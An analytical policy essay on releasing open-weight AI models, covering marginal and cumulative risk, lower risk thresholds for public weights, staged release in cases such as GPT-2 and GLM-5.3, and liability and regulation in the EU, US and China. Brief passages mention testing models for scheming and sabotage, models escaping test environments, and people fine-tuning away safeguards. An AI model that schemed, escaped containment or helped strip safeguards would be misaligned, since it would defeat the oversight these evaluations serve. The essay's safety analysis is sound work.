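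How the shares change with the assumptions is more informative than the shares themselves. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least casual misuse and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as attackers find substitutes faster. The assumed benefits of openness matter more than the speed of substitution. As they grow, the share falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. So two people can agree on everything about attackers and still disagree about a release because they value privacy, competition and local control differently.

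To use the method for a real decision, a developer would need figures that nobody has measured. These include how long each group takes to find an adequate substitute, how much harm is done by people who could act only because of an easy public release, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work. Without them, a developer can at least name the groups, list each one's substitutes, and write down what new fact would make it reconsider.

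### When small additions accumulate

The argument from marginal risk is sound for a single release, but it becomes less reliable when many developers use it in turn, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Epoch AI's index shows how this can happen. It measures general ability, not danger, but the two probably rise together.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Epoch AI's range of uncertainty |
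|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's range overlaps with the next one's, so every developer in the table could have said that its model was not clearly better than what people already had. But the first and last ranges don't overlap. Together the steps add 9.4 points in under 11 months, more than the average gap between open and closed models. Wallace and colleagues also warned that small steps can add up when they wrote about gpt-oss.

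Judging each release only by what it adds can leave no developer responsible for a danger. If two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release added no danger, because the other model was available anyway. Yet the danger would not exist if both had held back.

The marginal argument still corrects a real exaggeration. For misuse, the harm a release adds is roughly

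harm added = harm per day × days until a comparable open model would have appeared anyway

In the earlier example, published weights led to 10 harms a day for five years, or 18,250 in total. If those harms came from criminals using the model, and another developer would have published one equally useful to them four months later, the first release added only about 1,220 of them. This calculation doesn't apply to accidents caused by a fault peculiar to one model, since a substitute wouldn't have had that fault. It also assumes that the second developer would have published regardless of the first. If the second developer published only because the first one did, the first is responsible for much more than four months of harm.

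A developer can notice the accumulation by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with last month's. It could ask whether it would publish the new model if nothing had come out since, say, January 2025. If it wouldn't, a series of small increases has led to a release it would have refused to make all at once. But this comparison is more useful early. If nine models beyond that limit are already public, blocking the tenth doesn't recall the others, and Buytaert's second condition isn't met.

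The marginal argument is weakest for the most capable open model, because that model has no open substitute. Its developer can compare it only with closed models, which aren't equivalent even if they are just as capable. The host of a closed model can refuse a request, ban an account or repair a safeguard years after release. Kapoor and colleagues rightly say that an assessor should check how well such safeguards work and not assume that closed models are safe. But a misuser still gains something by moving from a mediocre safeguard to none. Mythos, a closed model with similar hacking ability to GLM-5.3, wasn't a substitute for it for most people, because Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release.

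A release can also add risk without adding any new capability. Compressing a model like Kimi K3 until it runs on a laptop gives almost nothing to skilled attackers who already have 64 processors, but it may give casual misusers access to nearly everything the model can do. It may do the same for the volunteers who maintain the software those misusers attack.

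## Setting thresholds and releasing in stages

Large developers promise certain safeguards once a model's dangerous abilities cross a set threshold. Many of these, such as filtering requests and banning accounts, work only when the developer hosts the model, so a level of ability that is tolerable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in one whose weights are public.

### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

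The yearly harm from one kind of misuse is roughly

harm = attempts × share that get past the developer's safeguards × share of those that succeed × damage from each

Suppose 200 people a year try to misuse a hosted model, and its safeguards stop all but four of them. If the developer publishes the weights, all 200 can use a copy without safeguards. To keep the expected harm the same, each of them would have to be one-fiftieth as likely to succeed as those four, so the open model would have to be much less capable.

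The factor of fifty comes entirely from the host's safeguards. If they stopped only half the attempts, the factor would be two, and the hosted model would need almost as low a threshold as the open one. Tse and colleagues argue for lower thresholds for open weights, but they concede that higher thresholds for hosted models assume effective controls inside the company. A developer should therefore measure how well its safeguards work before it sets a higher threshold for hosting.

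Their framework has four dimensions, which correspond loosely to the parts of this calculation:

- **Deployment environment** is where people use the model and who oversees that use. A host can apply the same rules to everyone, but someone with the weights may run them in a hospital, a bank or a bedroom.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause the harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. These groups help one another, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users.
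- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced actor could get from the model by training it further.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Examples include good computer security and checks by companies that sell DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can offset. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, if defences improve. The framework doesn't quantify any of this and relies on one overall judgment, so two careful assessors could easily disagree, though they should at least be able to say which dimension they disagree about.

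Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 shows why the third dimension is hard to judge. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its gains come from further training. Within a six-hour limit adjusted for speed, it built working attacks in 130 of 869 test tasks, against 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.AI writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Few outsiders could match Z.AI's training, but a well-resourced actor might have got similar results from the older weights. If even the developer was surprised, a threshold for open weights needs a generous margin.

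### What the companies have written

Zhang describes the companies' safety policies as if-then commitments. If a model crosses a lower threshold, the company may give access only to verified users, and if it crosses a high one, the company may withhold it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. He adds that British and American government bodies recognise restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so.

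Under its February 2025 policy, Meta would not release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe until the risk had fallen to a moderate level, and it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. But *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta then released its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against this policy. The policy didn't commit Meta to publishing one.

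OpenAI kept its ordinary "High" threshold for gpt-oss and applied it to both the version it planned to release and altered copies of it. Google's policy calls for stronger security around the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. By that reasoning, Google shouldn't publish such weights itself.

OpenAI's method and the lower threshold that Tse and colleagues propose partly overlap, because both allow for what alteration would add. A developer that tests only the released version needs a much lower threshold to allow for this. One that tests a well-trained altered copy has already counted it, but still needs a somewhat lower threshold than a host, because nobody can ban a misuser from using a downloaded copy and because training methods will improve.

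*Beyond the Binary* raises the problem that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly, which no single policy can solve.

### Three zones

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards.

| Zone | Condition | Release allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for altered copies | Full publication of the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards |
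| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers, gated access, or hosting while the developer evaluates publication |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | None until the developer has reassessed the model |

The yellow zone is the difficult one for open weights because staged release keeps a yellow model's risk tolerable only while the developer controls access. That control ends when the weights become public, so the model has to be green by then. Completing the release schedule doesn't make it green unless the model changes, outside defences improve, or new evidence shows that the developer overestimated the danger.

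Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change in the training data, later training, tools or form of release. Moving from hosting a model to publishing it is such a change.

### From internal use to public weights

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides before each one whether to proceed. The right-hand column shows results that should stop the next step.

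| Step | What the developer learns | What it can still reverse | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What altered copies can do, and how the model behaves with real tools | Almost everything, except damage the model does outside the company | An altered copy crosses the threshold, or the model gets out of its test environment |
| Vetted testers | What the company's own staff missed, and how long defenders need | Access, but not what testers have learned | Testers find a dangerous ability that the company missed, or serious holes remain open |
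| Hosted access | Common faults, and what people try to do with the model | Access and the model itself, but not answers already given | Serious misuse gets past the safeguards, or nobody can explain an incident |
| Gated download | How the model works on other people's machines | Only future downloads | Outside researchers get more from altered copies than the developer did |
| Public weights | How people alter and spread the model | Nothing | There is no next step |

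The most important decision comes before the gated download, because approved applicants can leak the file, as happened with LLaMA. A developer should therefore finish, before this step, every test that could change its mind, and treat the last row of the table as already decided.

A developer has other ways to learn most of what a gated download would teach it. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open-weight models, recommends giving vetted safety researchers direct access to a model's internal workings under controlled conditions. It also recommends hosted fine-tuning as a step between ordinary hosted access and publishing the weights. Customers train the model on their own data, while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke access. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than only letting customers query the model,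 but for the same reason the provider learns more about altered copies.

The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in claiming that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness. Tinker does little for users who need their own copies of the model. A gated download is useful to them, but mainly as a means of access and not as a safety measure.

### GPT-2 in 2019

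OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a language model that is small by today's standards. In February 2019 it announced that it would withhold the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version about a twelfth of that size, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

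OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers considered the model's invented news articles credible. A terrorism research group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI saw no strong evidence of actual misuse, and published the full model. It also published a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but warned that this wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone.

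None of these findings stopped a release. Withholding the original full-sized model protected very little after August 2019, when two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version ahead of the release schedule. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the weights of smaller, weaker models first. Each stage was irreversible, but because the weights were public, outsiders could modify the small models and show what people might do with the large one. Developers can't learn this as well from a hosted trial. Staged release fails for abilities that appear only at full size, but a developer worried about propaganda or fake pictures could still use it.

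### GLM-5.3 in 2026

Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. News reports show how short the stages were.

On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. But Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service also got access at launch, so the partner and subscriber stages overlapped unless the partners had started earlier. Z.AI published the weights on schedule on 28 August.

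The delay was still unusual. Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. They also reported that Z.AI would offer the model's most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. That restriction could work on the hosted service, but Z.AI can't enforce it on people who run their own copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

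The GLM-5.3 licence adds little control. It requires a security review only for organisations with a yearly turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), so the review is unlikely to apply to criminals.

Outsiders can't tell whether the two-week evaluation could have changed the decision to release the model. Diario TI wrote that publication depended on a satisfactory result, but Z.AI's model card doesn't define an unsatisfactory one. It lists scores on hacking tests but no results from the safety evaluation. Z.AI may already have known that the model could attack browsers about as well as Mythos and judged that defenders would benefit more than attackers, or it may have missed this capability. Publishing the evaluation would have helped others tell which was the case.

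Z.AI handled a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, differently. Users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, first tried it under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. Z.AI then revealed that it was the developer and published the weights. A trial like this can show what people like and where the model makes mistakes, but defenders can't prepare for an open release they don't know is coming.

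### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines describes a more complete path than Z.AI's. Defenders get hosted access first so they can find weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model, researchers can look inside it, and the public gets monitored access. The company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. It says the stages don't automatically end in publication, and that they have to move quickly because lessons about an old model soon become useless.

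Thinking Machines did not release its own first model, Inkling, in stages. It published the full weights on 15 July 2026 and offered hosted fine-tuning the same day, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Its post about staged release followed on 31 July. The company explains that Inkling was not among the most capable models, so it mainly asked whether publication would add material risk beyond that from existing open models.

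Before deciding, the company tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge and misuse, including with harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations looked for weaknesses, and one of them, Apollo Research, checked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also trained copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open models. These tests are sensible for a model behind the frontier.

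Testing delayed the release of a smaller model, Inkling-Small. When Thinking Machines released Inkling, it said that Inkling-Small's weights would follow "once that work is complete" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). The weights were out by the end of the month. Willison also noted that Inkling's documentation was much shorter than he expected from an American lab.

| Model | First step | Weights public | Did a step change the decision? |
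|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full size) | Announcement in February 2019, smaller versions from then on | November 2019 | No, although researchers found ways to misuse it |
| GLM-5.3 | Partners and subscribers, 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | Nothing published suggests so |
| Inkling | Testing inside and outside the company | 15 July 2026 | No |
| Inkling-Small | Preview, 15 July 2026 | By 31 July 2026 | Testing delayed the weights by about two weeks at most |

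### When stages don't work

All four models in the table eventually became public. The stages may still have been real checks, because a developer that tests carefully and builds mostly harmless models will approve most of them. A better test is whether the developer wrote down, before each stage began, a result that would have stopped the release. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify each step, what should pause progress or how to measure whether society is ready, though it plans to publish more detail. That admission is useful, but until the detail is published, readers can't tell whether its staged path differs from a slow launch.

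Companies find it especially hard to stop a release once they have announced a date. Z.AI's customers, investors and competitors all expected the weights around 28 August. A developer can reduce this pressure by announcing the conditions for publication instead of a date. One condition might be that no vetted team has scored above a set limit with an altered copy of the model. The developer can also let someone outside the product team decide whether the conditions have been met and the model can be published.

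Staged release also favours insiders, because the developer chooses the vetted partners and will probably choose large firms and organisations it already knows. These partners can repair their systems, learn to use the model and perhaps build products with it before anyone else. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may matter more to public safety than any of them, yet have no contact at the company. Z.AI offered a partial solution by letting volunteers have a GLM model scan their code for flaws without joining the partner programme.

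Shorter stages reduce insiders' advantage but leave everyone less time to prepare. The developer can also limit unfairness through measures such as public criteria and an application form. A demonstration page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, reproduces Z.AI's application form using the site's gated download feature, in which a person reviews each request. Restricted access could also be permanent. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, which would make favouritism a lasting problem.

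Developers also learn little about altered copies from hosted stages, as the earlier example of an uneventful trial showed. They should put most of their effort into the internal and vetted stages, where testers can alter the model, and use the hosted stage to look for ordinary faults.

### The day after publication

By 6 September, nine days after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads and listed 37 compressed versions and three that other people had trained further. Some of the downloads were surely repeats, but copies still spread quickly enough that any preparation begun after publication is late.

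If a model is good at hacking, software flaws should be repaired before its weights are released. Z.AI said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was still notifying the affected projects about others. Suppose maintainers repair flaws at a steady rate and take a month on average to repair each one. After two weeks they would have fixed about 37% of the flaws, or about 14% if the average were three months. A developer can replace these guesses with its own records, and publish the weights only when users have installed fixes for most of the serious flaws.

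The developer should also plan how to learn what happens to the copies, since it can't observe them directly. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for misuse of similar hosted models, which may be a clue to how people are using downloaded ones. The developer can also check hosting sites for altered versions. Both jobs need staff, and a company may be tempted to move all those staff to its next model on the day of release.

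Other people can do more if they have tools and contacts ready:

- **Hosting sites** need someone at the company to call, and an agreed rule for which altered copies to remove. They can also check who downloads or uploads the most dangerous ones.
- **Companies that run the model** need filters they can install with it. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned its open gpt-oss weights to make separate safety classifiers. These mainly stop accidents and casual misuse.
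- **Security and health agencies** need to see the results of the worst-case tests in advance. Centre for Future Generations recommends that agencies and AI safety institutes share information in both directions, so that the people testing models know what real attackers are doing.

The developer should also write down which new findings after release would make it move the model into the red zone, such as a published training method that doubles the model's score on a biology test. The plan has to say whom the developer will warn, in what order, and what each of them can do within a day. If nobody could do anything about some harm, the developer has counted on resilience that doesn't exist, and it should keep the model hosted until somebody has built the defence.

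## How regulators can set the care taken before release

A developer can promise to keep a dangerous model hosted until a defence exists, but it can also change its mind. Regulators can make care compulsory by requiring approval before release, ordering a product off the market afterwards, or letting developers release what they like and holding them liable for the harm. All three work on a hosted model. After a developer publishes the weights, an order to withdraw them achieves little, so regulators have to rely on approval and liability.

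### When developers won't pay for the harm

Liability leaves the developer to decide how careful to be. The developer usually knows its model better than any official, and if it has to pay for all the harm, it has a strong incentive to use that knowledge. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

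Lawyers call someone who can't pay "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that this can happen to firms as well as to individuals, even when they have insurance. The effect on care is easiest to see in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A developer spends *x* on care, which lowers the chance *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best amount for society is the one that minimises

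x + p(x) × h

A developer that only fears lawsuits minimises

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is everything the developer owns.

Suppose a release without any care has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs 10 billion euros, and each million spent on care cuts the remaining chance by 63%. The developer should spend 6.9 million, which leaves a chance of one in 10,000. If it owns only 500 million and has a 50% chance of being sued after a disaster, it expects a disaster to cost it only 250 million, so it spends 3.2 million. That is almost half the right amount, but it leaves a chance of one in 250, which is 40 times as high.

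A regulator can avoid this by setting a mandatory standard of care, but in Shavell's model it can't see how dangerous each party is, so it sets the same standard for all. Suppose there is a second developer with the same assets, whose model could do at most 100 million euros of harm. The table shows the spending on care in each case and the average total cost, which is spending on care plus expected harm.

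| Rule | Care for the 100 million model | Care for the 10 billion model | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.3 million | 6.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Liability only | 1.6 million | 3.2 million | 23.4 million |
| One standard for both | 6.2 million | 6.2 million | 7.2 million |

The single standard is much better than liability here, although it makes the harmless developer spend nearly three times too much. Shavell shows that using both is often best, because if liability makes the riskier parties exceed the standard, the regulator can lower it. But in this example liability never pushes anyone above 3.2 million, so the regulator has to keep the standard at 6.2 million, and liability adds nothing.

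If the regulator could tell the two developers apart, it could set a standard for each and reach the ideal. It can easily find out whether a release is patchable and whether its worst harm is reversible. These two facts don't fully describe a model, but they separate many harmless releases from the few dangerous ones.

Shavell wrote about accidents in general, so applying his model to open weights requires inference. Publishing the weights probably lowers *q* greatly. He notes that victims may not sue when the harm is hard to trace or spread over many people, and a downloaded model can cause both problems. A criminal who uses an altered copy at home leaves no record with the developer, and a small firm won't go to court over a 40-euro tax correction. Courts may also blame the criminal rather than the publisher.

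The effect of liability also depends on the developer's wealth. In the example, a company worth hundreds of billions with an even chance of being sued would spend 6.2 million on care, and the disaster would be only twice as likely as it should be. Liability gives the richest developers a fairly good reason to be careful but barely affects a start-up, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from small companies or from companies whose assets are in another country. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to price a risk that nobody can estimate well.

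Liability can also make developers too cautious. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, firms can't predict what they will have to pay, so some give up useful work. If society gains more from an innovation than the firm does, it can be better to set a safety standard beforehand and reduce or remove liability for firms that meet it. This would protect innovators such as a university group that publishes a small model for free.

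### Approving leniently and withdrawing later

Most regulators that approve products can also withdraw them. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) study how to combine these two powers with liability. They conclude that whenever regulators use approval, they should grant it leniently.

In their model, a firm tests a product that is either good or bad for society. It can give up, keep testing at a cost, or release the product. After release, people keep learning about the product from its use, and it stays on the market until somebody withdraws it. The firm earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release at once and never withdraw.

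How to regulate the care taken before release depends on whether the product has benefits that the firm can't charge for, such as the protection a vaccine gives to people who never bought it. If it has none, the law can make the firm pay for all the damage, and the firm will make the right decisions by itself. If it has some, full liability is too harsh, because the firm bears all the losses from a bad product but gets only part of the gains from a good one. The firm then gives up on testing too early and withdraws the product too soon.

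When a regulator can withdraw a product, the firm keeps its profits until the order comes, so it goes on testing doubtful products for longer than it would under liability. If testing is cheap, the firm also releases earlier.

When the regulator can use approval, withdrawal and liability together, the best mix depends on a cutoff. Below it, the regulator should approve and withdraw by the standards that are best for society, and use liability to stop firms from spending too much time on bad ideas. Above it, the firm already has too little reason to test, so the regulator should drop liability and both approve and withdraw more leniently than would otherwise be right.

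Henry and colleagues think this fits what regulators do. American aircraft makers face real liability and fairly light approval. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from its first flight to certification, and one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Drug companies face about twelve years of testing and little liability. But the 737 MAX also shows the risk of leniency, since two of them crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, before the authorities grounded the aircraft.

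The argument for leniency is quite strong for open weights. A company that gives its AI model away captures very little of what hospitals, researchers and small firms gain from it. Under the economic model here, regulators would spare such a company from liability and approve its releases readily.

The difficulty is that the model's leniency depends on the second stage. Henry and colleagues note that without a chance to withdraw, the problem goes back to an older one, in which the statistician Abraham Wald asked how much evidence to collect before a decision that nobody can reverse. For a release that nobody can withdraw, the regulator should at least be confident enough that

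confidence that it is good > loss if bad / (loss if bad + gain if good)

With the gain of 1 and loss of 9 from the earlier example of learning by use, the regulator has to be more than 90% confident that a release is safe. If outsiders' benefits raise the gain to 3, the required confidence drops to 75%. If the possible loss is 999, the required confidence is 99.7% even with the larger gain. Outsiders' benefits are therefore still a reason for leniency, but they matter mostly for releases whose worst case isn't much larger than their benefits.

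Subsidies could encourage testing more safely than lenient standards do. Henry and colleagues say that a regulator with unlimited money to pay for testing wouldn't need lenient standards at all. In practice, subsidies need funding, and firms have to report their costs honestly. But a government can encourage a small developer to test by lending it auditors and computing power, without lowering the standard for an irreversible step.

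In the model, liability makes the firm pay for each day that a bad product stays on the market, which gives it a reason to withdraw the product. A publisher of open weights can't end these payments by withdrawing the weights, so liability can only affect what it does before release. Henry and colleagues observe that if the harm comes all at once, as it might in an epidemic, liability gives even a firm that could withdraw its product no reason to do so, because the harm is already done.

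### When undoing is expensive

Some releases fall between a hosted model and a published one because a regulator could undo them, but only with some loss. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, include that loss in their calculation. Their main example is company mergers. American and European regulators approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and six years later the American regulator sued Facebook over its strategy of buying possible rivals.

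In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator doesn't know whether an activity is good for society until someone tries it. After one period everyone learns the answer, and the regulator can stop the activity at a cost *k*. They prove that the regulator should block the activity beforehand only if its expected effect is bad and *k* is above a threshold.

Suppose an activity has a 60% chance of gaining 2 in the first period and a 40% chance of losing 4, an average loss of 0.4. The second period is three times as long, so its gains and losses are three times as large. If the regulator can reverse its approval without loss, allowing the activity is worth 3.2 on average, because it continues into the second period only if it turns out well.

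| Cost of undoing | Value of allowing it | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | Allow, and stop it if it turns out badly |
| 4 | 1.6 | Allow, and stop it if it turns out badly |
| 8 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 12 or more | −1.6 | Block beforehand |

At 12 or more, stopping the activity costs at least as much as the harm it would prevent, so the regulator would let the activity continue even if it proved harmful. Published weights belong in that row.

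In this model, a regulator should never block an activity whose expected effect is good, however hard it is to undo. But this assumes that nobody learns anything unless the activity goes ahead, whereas an AI developer can test altered copies or host the AI model before publishing it. In the example, a hosted trial that revealed every harm would be worth up to 3.2, compared with −1.6 for publishing straight away.

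Ottaviani and Wickelgren also examine how firms respond to the threat of later withdrawal:

- Some firms abandon useful projects because they would bear the cost of undoing them. The regulator may then do better to promise not to look again.
- Some behave better while the regulator is watching. A merged company might keep its prices low to convince officials that the merger was good.
- If a firm can choose how hard its project is to undo, it makes undoing more expensive than is good for society. Facebook, for example, began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's.

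Publication is the extreme form of the last response. If regulators can withdraw hosted models but not open ones, a developer that fears withdrawal can avoid it by publishing its model. Most developers that publish do so for other reasons, such as attracting customers, and a company that sells access loses money by giving the model away. Even so, regulators shouldn't make publication an easy way to avoid their rules. Publication also ends the good behaviour in the second case, because the regulator can no longer threaten to withdraw the model.

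In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus study products that are hard to modify after someone finds a harm, such as asbestos and lead paint. They conclude that when the expected harm is very large, the regulator should have the power to ban a product without proof. Their regulator can act only after a product reaches the market, which is too late for open model weights, so the same reasoning supports a power to block their release.

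A firm won't look for harms if finding one brings only a fine and finding nothing brings no penalty. The paper finds that firms do no safety research of their own under the rules that would otherwise lead regulators to the right decisions. To get firms to do some, the regulator has to accept worse decisions elsewhere, for example by limiting fines even when the harm is large. An approval system for AI should therefore treat developers better for reporting a frightening test result than for never running the test.

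### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act requires early notice of the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but does not require approval before release. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the provider has to tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, early information is especially valuable for models meant for open release, because it may be harder to ensure that they comply afterwards.

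Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, a provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and information on use under a free licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that other providers must write for authorities and for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption doesn't apply, and the provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model, like any other provider of a model with systemic risk.

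The Commission's guidelines treat someone who retrains a model as a new provider only if the retraining takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. The makers of most altered copies therefore escape a provider's duties, and the Commission can hold only the original developer to them.

The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further on open weights than the Act does. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and Meta refused in 2025. Signatories agree to safeguards that are robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. They also agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, but a model is exempt from this duty if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.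 This exemption applies the argument from marginal risk and has the same weakness, because each stronger open model exempts more hosted models from the duty to guard their weights.

Suppose the Commission ordered the recall of an open-weight model a month after publication. The provider could close its hosted version and ask hosting sites to delete the files, which would stop a lot of casual use. But the order would bind only the provider, so a firm in Munich with its own copy could probably keep running it unless a national authority acted against the firm's product. The Act defines a recall by its aim, so the provider might have complied in full even if copies like this one stayed in use.

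The recall power therefore affects open weights mainly before release, because a developer that publishes carelessly risks a fine. This makes it a form of liability, and like other liability it deters less when the developer has few assets in Europe. The Commission can do more if the developer hosts the model in Europe before publishing the weights, because officials can then evaluate the model and restrict it while an order would still work.

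The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by defective AI can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid service may well fall outside the exemption, though courts will have to decide. The maker is responsible for missing safety updates only where supplying them is within its control, so this rule applies much more readily to hosted models than to downloaded ones.

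### American rules

No US federal law requires approval for AI models. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary programme that tests models' hacking abilities before release, and it does not plan to publish the rules. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* cites insiders who said the programme covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a risk to national security. The administration hasn't explained why it left out open weights. Tech Brew suggests that reviewing open models' safeguards would be rather pointless because anyone can remove them, and that the government probably wants American companies to publish more models to compete with Chinese ones.

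So the programme reviews the models that a provider can still correct and skips the ones it can't. That would make some sense if the only aim were to check refusals, but for measuring what a model can do, the priority should be reversed.

The US government has already shown that it can quickly force a hosted model offline. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The same directive would have had very little effect on a model whose weights were already published. For customers, though, the episode is a good argument for open weights,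 since a hospital running its own copy could have kept using it.

Some states have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The fine is up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

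California's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts. But the state can't refuse a release or order a recall. A report published on the same day as the weights informs the public about a decision that is already final. The law's size limits probably exclude many companies that publish open models.

### China's rules

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where the main rules apply to services rather than to published weights. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. If it finds illegal output, it must also stop that output and correct the model. The measures exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it as a service to the public in China. On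 a plain reading, they don't cover a developer that only publishes weights, or almost anything that foreigners do with those weights.

The second version of China's national framework for AI safety governance, published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model spread to whatever people build on it, and that criminals can use such models. The framework is guidance, not law. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but no published rule seems to have required it to.

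| | Before release | After release | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Early notice and risk assessment for the largest models | Restriction, withdrawal, recall and fines | Less paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| United States, federal | Voluntary review of hacking ability | Export directive, used on two hosted models | Reportedly left out of the review |
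| California and New York | Published plans and reports | Incident reports and fines | Same duties as closed models, for developers above the size limits |
| China | Security assessment of public services | Orders to correct or stop a service | Publishing the file alone appears to need no assessment |

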